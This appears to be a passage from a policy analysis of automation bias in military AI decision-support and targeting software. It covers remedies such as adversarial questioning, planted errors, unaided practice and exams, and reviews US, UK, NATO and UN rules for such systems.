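Simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations of an AI's output can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI, according to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that Kahn and colleagues cite. The designs that worked best made users engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

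A doctoral experiment with 156 participants tested ways to improve decisions made with AI on military cyber-intelligence tasks. Some participants worked through adversarial questions, which challenge the AI's conclusion. Others generated alternative scenarios or used aids for reasoning about probability, and a control group had no such help. Adversarial questioning worked best, raising decision accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control group, and it helped most when the evidence was ambiguous.

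The size of that gain is uncertain because the experiment had only about 39 people per method. The measured gain was 1.3 standard deviations, enough to lift an average participant above about 90 percent of the control group, and effects that large often shrink when researchers repeat a small experiment. The questions also take time. If they added two minutes per target, a staff handling 340 targets a day would need about 11 more hours of work, which two extra people could cover. An officer with 72 seconds per decision couldn't use them. After a few weeks, users might start giving the same answers without thinking, as people do when AI agents keep asking for permission.

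Another method is to hide the AI's advice until the user has made a judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other designs that interrupt quick acceptance. The designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. An armed force that chooses software by user preference may therefore pick the version whose advice users check least.

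Deciding before seeing the software's output can also cancel the time the software saves. Suppose an analyst needs five minutes to search a stretch of video and one minute to review the boxes the software has drawn on it. If she always searched before seeing the boxes, each stretch would take her six minutes instead of one. If the software hid its boxes on a random tenth of the video, her average would rise only to about a minute and a half per stretch. She would keep some practice at searching, and her supervisor could see what she finds without help.

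### Planted errors and periods without automation

Airport security has a similar problem with rare targets, because hardly any bags contain a weapon. X-ray machines at many airports therefore insert images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of real bags, then notify the screener that the item was a test. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) tested remedies using simulated luggage. Most failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked. The benefit lasted into later searches with rare targets and no feedback. The bursts mainly made people more willing to report a target, so they also led to more false alarms.

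A targeting system could plant errors in the same way, by adding some false labels and removing some correct ones. In the earlier illustration, where one label in a thousand is wrong, only about one odd-looking label in 26 is an error. With one planted error for every 50 labels, almost half of the odd-looking labels would be errors, so an analyst would have good reason to check each one.

Planted errors also measure how well people check. If an analyst reviews 10,000 labels that include 200 planted errors and catches 140, her commander knows that she catches roughly 70 percent of errors of that kind. At ten seconds a label, the planted errors add about half an hour of work. The main danger is that a planted target could reach a real strike list, so the software would have to remove every planted error before passing the data on. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because an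 analyst who gets good at noticing cows labelled as people may still miss a school listed as a barracks.

A simpler remedy is to give the whole task back to the person from time to time. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people monitor an automated engine display during a simulated flight while they did two other tasks by hand. All groups missed most of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some people then did the engine task themselves for ten minutes before the automation took back over. They later detected significantly more failures than people whose automation had never stopped.

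The effect may not carry over to more difficult work. The Polish doctors in the colonoscopy study still did some examinations without AI, but found fewer growths in them than before. If AI caused that drop, occasional unaided work didn't prevent it. But the doctors worked unaided when the clinic's schedule required it, and nobody measured or corrected their performance, so planned sessions with feedback might work better.

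### Keeping skills and drawing the competence line

No force can practise every task without machines, so it has to choose which ones to practise. Reid proposes that leaders sort tasks into those to hand to machines, those for people and machines to share, and those that soldiers must be able to do without a machine. Her "competence line" marks these divisions, and she wants commanders to train and test soldiers against it.

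In a logistics section that tracks fuel, a machine could add up the battalions' reports, and the section and its software could forecast together when fuel will run out. The captain would still need to be able to make a rough forecast by telephone and on paper, and to judge which battalion's figures to doubt. But a commander who assigns tasks one by one could give the collecting of reports to a machine without noticing that the captain learned to judge the reports by collecting them.

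Reid would let commanders decide which tasks their soldiers must do without AI. Commanders know the work best, but soldiers change units every few years. An analyst from a unit that practised reading raw video may end up working beside one whose last commander considered it unnecessary. A common minimum for each job, which commanders could add to, would avoid this mismatch.

Sampson (2026), in *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy*, reports that the US Army is renewing its emphasis on basic soldiering skills, such as using maps and compasses, for battlefields where GPS and radio may not work. Delaporte (2026), in *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence*, recommends similar preparation for AI, with forces learning both to exploit it and to operate without it, including in exercises with damaged networks.

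As a technical alternative, Delaporte also describes running AI models on vehicles and soldiers' own devices instead of in a distant data centre. This makes outages rarer, which reduces the need for people who can work without AI, but it doesn't help when a working model gives a wrong answer.

Regular practice without the software reduces an analyst's output only slightly on ordinary nights. If she finds 80 objects a night with good software and 60 without it, working unaided one night in ten would still leave her average at 78. The loss is greater in a crisis, when a commander will want all the objects she can find, so practice is likely to stop when the unit is busiest. Scheduling the unaided test for a fixed date, as armies do with fitness and marksmanship tests, would make it harder to skip.

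People who are still learning risk "mis-skilling", a term Augier and Porchia borrow from medicine for learning to do a task wrongly because of AI. For instance, a recruit who learns from software that always labels a certain water tanker as a fuel truck will make the same mistake, and practising alone will only reinforce it. She needs an instructor or verified examples to correct her. Software that gives hints instead of answers, as in the Turkish mathematics experiment, may help too.

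### Rules for decision support

The main American rule on autonomy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, but not software, such as Maven, that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that such software has escaped scrutiny because people assume, wrongly in their view, that it preserves human judgement.

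A White House memorandum in June ordered the update by early September, but none appears to have come out by early December. The memorandum also ordered annual reviews, but it didn't specify whether the new version should include decision support. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations, as well as by weapons.

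CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* favours treating software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data and selects targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would instead add guidelines on decision support to the directive. They want logs that auditors can read, a legal review of the software, a named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and careful human review of every such target at each stage of targeting.

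The burden of careful review is mostly staffing. If each target is reviewed at four stages, for ten minutes each time, 340 targets a day would take about 227 hours of work, or 28 people on eight-hour shifts. At 1,000 targets a day, it would take 83 people. Those are small numbers for a force with more than 100,000 Maven users, though few of those users are qualified to judge a target. For moving targets, the 40-minute delay would matter more than the staffing.

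The US Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection and to give the people in control enough information to monitor them. It would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Near misses are especially useful because they are much more common than accidents and the people involved survive to explain what happened. The House Armed Services Committee's draft includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

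The Senate draft leaves much of the work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to make sure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A thorough test would include the operators as well as the software, which takes more time and staff than running a program on stored data, so the office might not be able to carry out the tests the bill requires.

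Hudson Institute analyst Clark says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that Congress wants "some kind of governance" for the decision-support software that US forces used to plan strikes on Iran. Oversight bodies have paid little attention to how people use such software. The doctoral study with 156 participants also examined 30 government oversight documents, only two of which explicitly addressed automation bias.

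The 2023 Political Declaration asks states to train everyone who uses military AI or approves its use, so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. This includes people who work with decision-support systems, both the analyst who proposes a target and the commander who approves it. But the commitment is political and carries no penalties, and a state could meet it with a one-hour slide presentation.

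The United Nations talks in Geneva cover only autonomous weapons. Their draft text of May 2025 would have states "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This goes further than training because someone has to measure the bias to detect it. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026. In July, Just Security reported that states still disagreed about how to define the weapons.

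The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 principles apply to AI in general and require that the relevant people appropriately understand a system and its output. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, sets out how staff must put them into practice. According to Delaporte, NATO requires AI to be trustworthy as a condition of use, which includes people being able to audit it. None of these texts specifies how many errors a reviewer should be able to catch.

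The recommendations from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, come closer to an enforceable standard. People who use decision support in lethal operations would have to pass an exam suited to their role. Their units would need regular certification and would share performance figures with data scientists and testers. Commanders would decide in advance when and where staff may use the software. Each unit would have a "responsible AI officer" who records the software's flaws and the users' mistakes, much as safety officers already report accidents.

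It isn't clear whether any armed force has adopted these recommendations for decision-support software. The Pentagon's general chatbot platform falls far short of them, with about one trained person for every forty users in May 2026. If 20,000 of Maven's users worked on lethal operations and each spent three days a year preparing for and sitting the exam, that would take 60,000 working days a year, or roughly 270 people's full-time work.

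The content of the exam would determine whether that time was well spent. Asking officers to define automation bias would mainly test their memory, and written answers can hide a loss of practical skill, as they did with the infantry captains. A better exam would give officers a queue of realistic targets with a few planted errors, at the pace of a real operation, then have them finish the shift with the software switched off.
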